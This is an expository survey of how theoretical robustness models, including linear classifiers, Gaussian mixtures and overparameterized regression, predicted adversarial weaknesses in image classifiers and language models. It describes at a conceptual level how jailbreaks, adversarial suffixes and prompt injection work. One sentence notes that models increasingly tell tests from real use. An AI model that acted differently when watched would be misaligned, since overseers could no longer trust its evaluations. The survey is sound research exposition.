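# How well simplified theoretical models of robustness have predicted the vulnerabilities of language models

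## Simplified models of robustness and what counts as a prediction

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right output when someone tampers with its input, or when the inputs it receives in use differ from its training data. A model can score very well on ordinary tests without being robust. Most early work on the robustness of neural networks concerned image classifiers. Researchers have since turned to language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, where the main worry is that a model will give dangerous help that its developer trained it to refuse.

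Real neural networks are too complicated to analyse exactly, so theorists study simplified mathematical models in which they can calculate robustness exactly or prove bounds on it. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), a set of summer-school lecture notes, describes a common approach in which theorists find a tractable version of a problem that is intractable for neural networks, solve it, then transfer the answer back "and hope it works". The notes list four problems where this does work, including pruning networks and poisoning training data. The list does not include adversarial robustness, which the notes call a major open problem.

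### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An image classifier takes a picture, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a label such as "panda". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly by changing the picture so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. They named such inputs adversarial examples. They found the changes with an optimization procedure, and random changes were much less effective. On images of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time after the addition of random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, while optimized changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

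This is an error because the right answer doesn't change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of an altered picture of a panda that looks to a person exactly like the original. Any label other than "panda" is therefore wrong, and a computer can count the mistakes.

Language models fail in a different way. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer gives it safety training, for instance by rewarding it for declining to help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks use role-play or social engineering. Others append an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) found by a search procedure.

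Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain why the mathematics of the image case does not carry over directly. An attacker on an image classifier has to stay close to the original picture, because replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog" proves nothing. Dangerous instructions are forbidden whatever the user typed, so there is no original to stay close to, and researchers almost always let the attacker use any text at all. Success also becomes a judgement: someone, or more often another language model, must decide whether the output was really harmful. (Rando and colleagues conclude that problems of this kind are less clearly defined than the earlier ones, as well as harder to solve and to evaluate.)

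*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that an unconstrained attacker can beat any image classifier by swapping the picture, whereas unconstrained attacks on language models still took considerable manual effort in early 2025. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes better training against attacks during 2025 and falling success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. According to Rando and colleagues, defending image classifiers against small changes to images remains a largely unsolved problem after more than a decade.

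### The terms the theory uses

A *linear classifier* multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes based on whether the total is positive or negative. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of images.

To limit an attacker, theorists need a *norm*, a way of measuring the size of a change. The usual ones, according to the survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), are the Euclidean norm, which measures straight-line distance, and the maximum norm, which takes the largest change to any single feature. The *perturbation budget* is the largest change allowed. A budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm, common in image work, lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Standard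 accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy when the attacker makes the most damaging changes the budget allows. For the classifier of 3s and 7s, an attack with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error from 1.6% to 99%. The budget is one part of a *threat model*, which states what the attacker may change and know, what resources the attacker may use, and what counts as success.

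A *Gaussian mixture* is a made-up source of data in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud around its own average, as measurements of two bird species might cluster around two typical sizes. Theorists like it because they can work out error rates by hand.

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacked inputs paired with the right response. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the aim as

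min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, Δ the set of changes within the budget, and L the loss, a score of how wrong the model is. The inner step finds the worst allowed change to each example, and the outer step adjusts the model to do better on it. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network with a simple form of this, its error on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

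Regression fits a function to numerical data. It is *overparameterized* when the function has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the data, such as a polynomial with twenty coefficients fitted to ten points. *Interpolation* means that the curve passes through every data point exactly, measurement errors included. The *Lipschitz constant* is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. For f(x) = 3x it is 3, so an attacker who can move x by up to 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.3. A low constant therefore guarantees some robustness.

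Regression is closely connected to neural networks because, in certain limits, a very wide network trains exactly like a model that is linear in its parameters. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe these limits in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They add that such linearized models often overstate how much data real networks need, since they cannot learn new features. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning language models, the later stage of training that includes safety training, happens close to this linear regime.

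The *attack success rate* is the share of test requests on which an attack gets the forbidden output within a stated number of attempts. If an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 requests, with ten attempts at each, the rate is 30% at ten attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that the rate counts requests on which the attack succeeds, not individual attempts, so it can rise just because the tester allows more attempts. The *single-attempt rate*, the probability that one attempt on a given request succeeds, does not rise with the number of attempts allowed.

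*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it meets in use. For example, a classifier of wildlife photographs may be used with cameras in new places, where the backgrounds and lighting are different. Distribution shift can happen without an attacker, but some jailbreaks exploit it. *Jailbroken* (2023) attributed the failures of safety training to a conflict between the goals of helpfulness and safety, and to a mismatch between how far the model's abilities generalize and how far its safety training does. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the mismatch for newer work, explaining that general training covers far more data than safety training, so a model may be able to answer an unfamiliar kind of request without having learned to refuse it.

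### Four grades of prediction

Theories of robustness differ in how much they specify, and it would be unfair to score them all on one scale.

The weakest grade of prediction is *existence*, the claim that a certain kind of failure exists. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a blend of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. They prove, within that framework, that if the model has any nonzero probability of a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out. The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find that prompt.

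*Direction* is the claim that one quantity rises or falls with another. Tsipras and colleagues construct a task in which greater robustness means lower accuracy. One feature of the input agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and the attacker's budget is too small to reverse it. Many other features are each barely informative but give over 99% accuracy when combined, and a small budget is enough to push all of them towards the wrong class. To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier has to rely on these features that the attacker can manipulate. In this setting, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The 19% follows from the choice of 95%, which Tsipras and colleagues describe as fairly arbitrary, so for real networks the result predicts only a direction.

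A theory at the next grade predicts the shape of a curve. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a Gaussian mixture in which one training example is enough for high standard accuracy. It proves that, for a fixed perturbation budget, robust accuracy takes roughly √d times as many examples, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of input features. With 10,000 features, that is about a hundred times as many, but the theorem doesn't pin down the constants, so the testable prediction is the growth with d.

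The grade of prediction that is easiest to refute is a number for a real system. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study models that fit noisy training data so closely that they fit some of the noise. They prove, under broad conditions, that such a model with p parameters, trained on n examples of dimension d, has a Lipschitz constant at least of order √(nd/p). About n parameters are enough to fit the data, but fitting it smoothly takes about nd. They apply this result to ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, and estimate that a good robust model would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters.

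Quantitative predictions of this kind are rare. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that deep learning has relatively few theories that extrapolate reliably to very different conditions. Simon and colleagues are more hopeful and want theories that make unambiguous quantitative claims, but the work they describe favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees about the worst case, which is what an attacker looks for.

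### Forecasts and explanations after the fact

Researchers make a forecast before they see the data that test it. When they explain a result after the fact, they already know the result and look for assumptions that produce it. Such an explanation may well be right, but its agreement with the data is weaker evidence, since they could have kept adjusting the assumptions until the explanation fit.

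Many papers both explain known results and predict new ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are fragile because they behave too linearly, they were explaining what Szegedy and colleagues had already found. Their argument also implied that an attack that treats the network as if it were linear, and so needs very little computation, should work. They built that attack and it worked on a range of networks. This counts as a successful prediction, even though it was tested in the same paper.

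Bubeck and Sellke show most clearly the difference between matching known results and forecasting new ones. They compared their law with published experiments on handwritten digits, in which robust models had appeared at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The law gave 1 million to 10 million, after they replaced the 784 pixels of each image with an "effective dimension" of between 15 and 150 because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. The ImageNet figure, by contrast, was a forecast, since the networks robustly trained for that task had only 100 million to 1 billion parameters. It depends heavily on the effective dimension, which Bubeck and Sellke assumed to be a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 values in each image. They also mention a published estimate of about 40, which would lower the required size to roughly 560 million parameters, a size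 that already existed. They give reasons why that estimate may be too low for their purpose, and they call the whole exercise highly speculative.

For language models, it is harder to say whether the theory came before the evidence. Most of the theory above dates from before 2023 and concerns images, so in one sense it was all prediction. But applying it to language models means deciding what d corresponds to in a conversation and how to define the attack budget when an attacker can write unlimited text, and people usually make those choices after seeing how jailbreaks behave. Wolf and colleagues wrote about language models directly, but users were already sharing jailbreaks by then. Since such prompts were already known to exist, the more testable part of their result is that the probability of the bad behaviour increases with the length of the prompt.

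### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof establishes what follows from its assumptions, and a lower bound like that of Schmidt and colleagues also covers any richer setting that contains the simple one. But Xiong and colleagues note that most derivations rest on data far simpler than real data. A controlled experiment changes one thing, such as the size of the training set, and holds the rest fixed, so it can identify a cause, at least for the models and sizes in the experiment. A statistical forecast fits a curve to measurements that need few resources and extends it to ones that need many. It can give numbers without any account of the mechanism, but it fails if the pattern changes beyond the measured range. Comparing many existing models reveals regularities that no single experiment would, but the cause often stays unclear because the models differ in many ways at once. Red-teaming,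 in which people or programs deliberately try to break a system, supplies what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", since one success establishes that the weakness is real, though a failed attempt establishes much less. In Schwinn and colleagues' terms, attacks give a lower bound on the worst possible damage, and only a mathematical certificate gives an upper bound. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer difficulty, which is that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour under test may not carry over.

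### Eight predictions

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a 1% single-attempt success rate, which gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

Transfer means that an attack built against one model also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues measured it between small digit classifiers and found that 2% to 87% of the attacked images fooled a second model, depending on the pair. Tsipras and colleagues later suggested that attacks transfer because models that learn from the same kind of data come to rely on the same weak features.

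Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line*, a study of distribution shift. When they plotted accuracy on the new data against accuracy on the old data, with both axes rescaled, the points fell close to a straight line for many shifts. They proposed a Gaussian model to explain this pattern after they had found it.

| Prediction | What the theory implies | Grade | Source | Timing |
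|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional fragility | With a fixed budget per feature, the attacker's effect on a linear score grows in proportion to the number of features | Form of the curve | Goodfellow and colleagues | Explained a known failure, then forecast that a cheap attack would work |
| Cost in accuracy | Training for robustness lowers standard accuracy | Direction | Tsipras and colleagues | Explained a drop that others had also seen |
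| Need for more data | Robust learning takes about √d times as many examples | Form of the curve | Schmidt and colleagues | Proved and compared with image experiments in one paper |
| Effect of size | Smooth fitting of noisy data takes about nd parameters, where n would do for fitting alone | Form of the curve; a number for ImageNet | Bubeck and Sellke | After the fact for digits, forecast for ImageNet |
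| Effect of prompt length | Some prompt brings out any behaviour of nonzero probability, and longer prompts do so more surely | Existence; direction | Wolf and colleagues | Existence already known; length tested in the same paper |
| Growth with repeated attempts | Success on a request rises as 1 − (1 − p)^K | Form of the curve | Chouldechova and colleagues | A forecast wherever testers measure p first |
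| Transfer between models | Attacks on one model work on others that learned from similar data | Existence | Tsipras and colleagues | Explained a finding from 2013 |
| Behaviour under shift | Accuracy on new data follows accuracy on old data along a line | Form of the curve | Miller and colleagues | Gaussian model proposed after the data |

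## Proofs about linear classifiers and Gaussian mixtures

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues published their linear account of adversarial examples in December 2014. They looked for an explanation that would cover both deep networks and plain linear classifiers, because both had the same weakness. The usual guess at the time was instead that the examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps with some overfitting.

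A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, where the x's are the d input features and the w's are their weights. Suppose the attacker may change every feature by up to ε. Changing one feature by ε moves the score by ε times the size of that feature's weight. The attacker can raise some features and lower others, so that every movement pushes the score the same way. The largest possible change in the score is therefore

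ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Multiplying all the weights by ten would not change any decision, so comparing classifiers requires a fixed scale. A common choice is to make the squares of the weights add up to 1. If the weights are also equal in size, each is 1/√d, their absolute values add up to √d, and the largest possible change in the score is ε√d. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.02, each weight is 0.01 and each feature contributes only 0.0002, but together they move the score by 2. If the features change in random directions instead, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundred times less.

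This is why random noise does so little harm. Training on random noise is also a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random changes as large as the attack was allowed to make, and the error on attacked images was still 86% to 90%, about the same as with no defence.

Moving the score by 2 can change the decision only if the score was within 2 of zero. Suppose each feature averages 0.03 in the direction of the right class, with noise of standard deviation 1. The score then averages 3, also with a standard deviation of 1. The attack lowers that average to 1, and accuracy falls from 99.87% to 84%. If each feature averages 1 instead, the score averages 100 and the same attack has almost no effect on accuracy. If a single feature carries all the weight, the score moves by only 0.02, however many other features there are. A classifier is therefore fragile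 when it relies on many features that are each so weakly informative that the attacker's small change to each one can cancel much of its signal, and not merely because it has many dimensions.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that most neural networks behave almost linearly because they are built from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Their attack calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the loss. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it raised one network's error rate to 87%. They also tested a strongly nonlinear network that responds only to inputs near certain stored patterns. It still misclassified 55% of attacked images of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with about 98% for a more typical network.

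*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this account. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that they behave as one linear function within a region of inputs and as a different one across the border. The paper found that an image and its attacked version lay in different regions, whereas they would lie in the same region if the linear account were literally right. The networks were also significantly more nonlinear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. These results count against the explanation more than against the forecast, because the attack took little compute and still worked. It only needs the slope at the starting point to be a rough guide to what happens further on.

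The linear account implies that an attacker who controls many tokens in a language model's input can combine many small influences into a large change in whatever internal score separates answering from refusing. It also predicts that this change grows in proportion to the number of adjustable features if the average weight stays the same, and with the square root of that number if the weights shrink so that their squares still sum to 1.

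Several assumptions have to carry over to language models. The model must have such a score, and the score must respond roughly linearly to what the attacker changes. Measurements of linear refusal directions are relevant here. The attacker must be able to work out whether each change raises or lowers the score, and the evidence in favour of refusing must not grow as fast as the attacker's influence. The hardest assumption to defend is that the effects of separate changes add up, because replacing one word with another is a jump rather than a small step, and its effect depends on the words around it.

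### Why robustness can take more examples

In April 2018, Schmidt and colleagues tried to explain why an adversarially trained network could fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but was only 47% accurate on new images under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered new images was about 87%. They suspected a shortage of training data, and looked for a simple setting in which they could prove that robustness requires more data.

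In their Gaussian mixture, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + noise

where θ is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to d (for instance, all ones). The noise is independent in each feature, with a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4). The learner doesn't know θ and has to estimate it from labelled examples.

They proved two main results. For ordinary accuracy, one example is enough: multiply it by its label, use the result as the weights of a linear classifier, and with high probability the error is at most 1%. For robust accuracy against changes of up to ε per feature, no learning method does appreciably better than guessing unless it has more than about ε²√d / log d examples. Averaging about ε²√d labelled examples is enough, provided that ε is at most 1/4. (If ε is tiny, below about d^(−1/4)/4, a single example gives robustness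 too.)

Cagnetta and colleagues give a short general derivation, but a worked case shows more easily where the √d comes from. In this case θ is all ones, with 10,000 features, noise of standard deviation 5 and a perturbation budget of 0.25. Each weight learned from one training example is then 1 plus this noise, so any single weight is mostly noise. But the errors in the 10,000 weights are independent and largely cancel when the classifier adds up its score for a new input. The score averages about 10,000 toward the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The average is nearly four standard deviations from zero, so accuracy is above 99.99%.

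The attack depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which can't cancel because none are negative. With so much noise, the absolute values average about 4.07 and sum to about 40,700, so the attacker can move the score by 0.25 × 40,700, or about 10,200. That is slightly more than the average score of 10,000, so robust accuracy is close to 50%. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, and with four examples robust accuracy rises to 99.97%.

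Now suppose there are 100 million features. Since d^(1/4) is ten times larger, the noise can rise to 50, and one example still gives more than 99.99% ordinary accuracy. But the weights are also ten times noisier, and robust accuracy passes 50% only with slightly more than 100 examples. With ten thousand times as many features, robust accuracy requires about a hundred times as many examples, which is the √d growth. The size of the gap between the ordinary and robust requirements at any particular d depends on the constants. Here, at 10,000 features, the gap is only between one example and a few.

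This calculation covers one way of learning, but the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers all of them. They assume that θ was drawn at random. After only a few examples, the best possible estimate of θ is close to zero in every feature, so the attacker can subtract it from inputs of the positive class and add it to inputs of the negative class without exceeding the budget. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples, so any classifier learned from them errs about half the time. The attacker makes the same change to every input in a class and doesn't need to know which classifier is in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves a similar gap for a more general family of Gaussian models.

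### Ways to close the gap

Schmidt and colleagues also described data for which a nonlinear classifier can close the gap. In their second model, every feature is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for both ordinary and robust accuracy. In tests on real images, a rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

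Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, show that robust error can also differ greatly between Gaussian mixtures that are equally easy to classify without an attacker. In one of their mixtures, each class average lies 6/√d from the midpoint between the classes in every feature. In the other, it lies 6 from the midpoint in a single feature. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 6/√d, the best possible classifier for the first mixture can only guess, while the best one for the second makes almost no errors when there are many features. They prove that the lowest achievable robust error equals the lowest ordinary error after the two class averages are moved as close together as the attack allows. The difficulty therefore depends on how much separation remains after the attack, which the number of features alone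 doesn't determine.

Other replies keep the original mixture but show that the extra examples don't need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues use self-training, in which they fit a first classifier to a few labelled examples, use it to guess labels for many unlabelled ones, and average the results. The first classifier is accurate, though not robust, so most of its guesses are right and the errors in the average shrink as unlabelled examples are added. They prove that this achieves high robust accuracy with no more labels than ordinary accuracy requires. Their guarantees use 72 times as many examples in total as would be enough if all were labelled, though that factor stays the same as d grows. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reached much the same conclusion in the same month.

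*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that needs only one label. The method finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is approximately the line through the two class averages, and uses the label to decide which end is positive. It needs a number of unlabelled examples proportional to d rather than √d.

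The idea also worked on real images. With 500,000 extra unlabelled photographs, Carmon and colleagues reached 62.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.4% for the best earlier network they list. On a dataset of house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with true ones added at most one percentage point. Ordinary training with the same extra photographs left robust accuracy at zero, so robust training was still necessary.

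The counterpart of the original theorem for language models is that learning to refuse disguised requests takes many more examples than learning to refuse plain ones. The theory also predicts that this gap grows with √d, but d could be the number of tokens, the number of values in the vectors that represent them, or something much smaller. The theorem also assumes that the noise in each feature is independent and that the perturbation budget per feature stays fixed as d grows. Xiong and colleagues surveyed 77 papers on data and robustness and note that most such work includes experiments only on images, so it offers little help with text.

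The assumption that fits language models worst is that the learner starts out knowing nothing about θ. Safety training begins with a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it not labeled for harm. If that earlier training taught the model to represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, the model is in a similar position to the learner in the self-training proofs, which needs few labels. The main difficulty would then be adversarial training on enough attacked inputs, and a shortage of labels would matter much less. The prediction that robustness requires more data may therefore still hold for attacked training data, but there is little reason to expect the √d factor to carry over.

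### The conflict between accuracy and robustness

In the Gaussian mixture, enough data makes a classifier robust without lowering its ordinary accuracy. In May 2018, Tsipras and colleagues wanted to explain a loss of ordinary accuracy that more data did not remove. They had seen adversarial training sometimes improve the ordinary accuracy of networks trained on few examples, especially on handwritten digits, but lower it when the networks were trained on the full datasets.

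The made-up task described earlier combines one strong feature that is right 95% of the time with d weak ones. Each weak feature averages η in the direction of the correct label, with noise of standard deviation 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature alone gives the right answer 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the correct direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the correct sign 99.87% of the time.

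An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class. The average of the weak features then moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

The general bound comes from inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. In unaltered data, the strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes errors on only 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases. Once the attacker has shifted the weak features, 95% of inputs show the same kind of disagreement, but now the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the natural disagreements, so it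 again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which gives the 19% limit on robust accuracy. By the same reasoning, a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can have up to 76% robust accuracy.

This holds for every classifier, regardless of its complexity or how much data it was trained on. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that a standard linear classifier, trained normally on this task, has over 99% ordinary accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature and brings both accuracies to 95%.

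### What changes when the classes are well separated

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from how the task was set up. In that artificial task, the two Gaussian distributions overlap, the strong feature is sometimes wrong, and the attacker can move each weak feature by the whole distance between its two class averages. They measured four image datasets and found no such overlap between classes. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while attackers are usually allowed to change each pixel by at most 0.031. They excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images from two of the other datasets.

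Yang and colleagues then prove that, with such separation, a classifier can be accurate on both unmodified and attacked inputs. If inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can choose the class with the closest possible member. An attacker who moves an input by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

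Even so, the networks they trained showed it. With ordinary training, a CIFAR-10 network had 93.8% ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy to 83.5% and raised robust accuracy to 43.5%. The adversarially trained network was about 93% accurate on its training images under attack, so it again failed mainly to generalize to new images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised their best robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering ordinary accuracy.

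The existence proof leaves this gap open because its classifier uses every possible member of each class, and a learner sees only a sample. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) bounds the robust error of linear classifiers learned from a sample. If the classes are only just far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, then for any learning method there are data in d dimensions on which its robust error is at least of order d/n after n examples, although ordinary error can fall as fast as 1/n. In this case only one boundary is robust, and the learner can locate it only from examples near the edges of the classes. If the classes are farther apart, robust error can also fall like 1/n, at a rate that depends on the extra distance and not on d.

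More general results show that training may not find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any size of training set, there are data for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and accuracy is easy to learn, but robustness is impossible to learn. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) constructs cases in which a simple classifier is accurate, but a robust one has to be much more complex. A learner that considers only simple classifiers therefore can't achieve both accuracy and robustness, even though the data allow both. Yang and colleagues' objection refutes the claim that the conflict is unavoidable for these images, but it doesn't show that current training methods can avoid it.

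If the result of Tsipras and colleagues applies to language models, training a model to resist jailbreaks should make it somewhat worse at handling ordinary requests, for instance through over-refusal, but the result doesn't predict how much worse. For the result to apply, the model must recognize harmful requests partly by cues that an attacker can easily change, such as wording or tone. The cues an attacker can't change, such as what the answer would enable someone to do, must also be less accurate by themselves than all the cues together. Both conditions seem plausible, but neither follows from the proof.

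The objection about separation is harder to apply to language models, because it needs a measure of distance between requests and a limit on how far the attacker can go, and jailbreak research usually sets no such limit. Requests can also overlap in a way that examples in the image collections mostly do not. A nurse and someone planning a poisoning may ask about the lethal dose of a medicine in exactly the same words. If the right response depends on who is asking, training cannot separate the two cases from the text alone, and some loss is unavoidable even without an attacker. This overlap disappears if the developer's policy judges only the text, because identical requests then always get the same label, though two requests with different labels might still be only a few words apart.

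## Proofs about overparameterized regression

### Fitting noise without losing accuracy

Model size plays little part in most proofs about Gaussian mixtures, so theorists often study it using regression with noisy labels. When a linear regression has more weights than training examples, infinitely many choices of weights fit every label exactly, including its noise.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, study the choice whose squared weights have the smallest sum. This is the minimum-norm interpolator,

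θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

where each row of X is one training input and y is the list of labels. Gradient descent, the standard training method of repeatedly adjusting the weights a little to reduce the error, converges to this solution if all the weights start at zero, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) points out.

Bartlett and colleagues worked out when fitting noisy data perfectly, which statistics textbooks often present as a mistake, does almost no harm to average accuracy. They call this benign overfitting. It requires that the inputs vary only slightly in many directions, far more than there are training examples. The model can then use those directions to fit the label errors, with little effect on its predictions for new inputs, which also vary little in those directions. Noise of variance σ² adds roughly σ²(k/n + n/R) to the average squared error, where n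 is the number of examples, k the number of high-variance directions, and R the effective number of low-variance ones.

For example, suppose the right answer is the first feature, which has variance 1, and the labels contain noise of variance 1. Each input also has 10,000 irrelevant features, each with variance 0.0001. With 100 training examples, the formula gives 1/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.02. The typical prediction is off by the square root of this, about 0.14, even though the model exactly reproduces training labels that are typically off by 1.

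### Why the same fit is fragile

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, add an attacker who can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to α. The most damaging move is along the weight vector, and it shifts the prediction by α‖θ̂‖, where ‖θ̂‖ is the length of that vector. If R_std is the average squared error without an attack and R_adv the error with one, then

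α²‖θ̂‖² + R_std ≤ R_adv ≤ 2(α²‖θ̂‖² + R_std)

with ‖θ̂‖² averaged over the random labels.

In the example, the true rule's weight vector has length 1, but the fitted rule's has length about 10. The low-variance features of an input have a combined length of about 1, so the model needs extra weights of length about 1 to absorb a label error of 1. It does this for 100 examples in nearly perpendicular directions, so the extra weights have a combined length of about √100 = 10. A new input points in an unrelated direction, so the extra weights have little effect on it. But an attacker with α = 0.1 can move the input in the direction of the extra weights and shift the prediction by about 1, which raises the squared error from 0.02 to at least 1.03. Under the true rule, the same attacker could shift the prediction by only 0.1.

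More data can make this worse. With 10,000 examples and 100 million low-variance features that have the same total variance, the average squared error falls to about 0.0002, but the same attacker can now shift the prediction by 10. Hao and Zhang prove more generally that, under the conditions for benign overfitting and unless the noise is very small, ordinary error goes to zero as the data grow while adversarial error goes to infinity. If the labels contain no noise, the fitted weight vector is never longer than the true one and the fragility disappears. The fragility therefore comes from fitting noise, which a large number of parameters only makes possible. They also prove that, under further conditions, penalizing large weights cannot keep both errors small, whatever the strength of the penalty.

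Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, extend the question to every method that fits the training labels exactly or almost exactly. An attacker who can move an input by r may be able to reach a training point, where the prediction reproduces a noisy label. As long as this is unlikely, the added error is of order nr^d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions, so it grows with the amount of data. In a simulation with 80 examples and one input dimension, an interpolating method had an error of 0.093 without an attack, compared with 0.072 for an ordinary smooth fit. Under an attack with r = 0.05, the interpolating method's error rose to 0.827 and the smooth fit's to 0.158.

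The term nr^d limits this result in high dimensions. With r = 0.1 and d = 20, n would have to be around 10²⁰ for the term to matter, ignoring constants. The damage that no interpolator can avoid is therefore large only when the data vary in few directions. The minimum-norm interpolator can be fragile in high dimensions too.

Training on attacked inputs can change the outcome. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that linear classifiers trained this way can fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal error, both with and without an attack, if the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang note that this result requires low noise.

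### The law of robustness

Other researchers have tried to establish how smooth any fit can be for a given number of parameters, whatever the fitting method. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured that a two-layer network with k neurons that fits n random points must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k). In their experiments, networks with one neuron per training point stayed about equally smooth as the input dimension d grew, while networks with only about 10n/d neurons became steeper roughly in proportion to √d.

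Bubeck and Sellke then proved the much more general law that led to their estimate for ImageNet. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, which is the squared error that even an ideal predictor would make. With high probability, every model f in a class with p parameters satisfies

if (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − ε, then Lip(f) ≥ C (ε/σ) √(nd/p)

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant, C is a constant up to logarithmic factors, and ε is how far the training error lies below the noise level. A model can only get below that level by fitting some of the noise.

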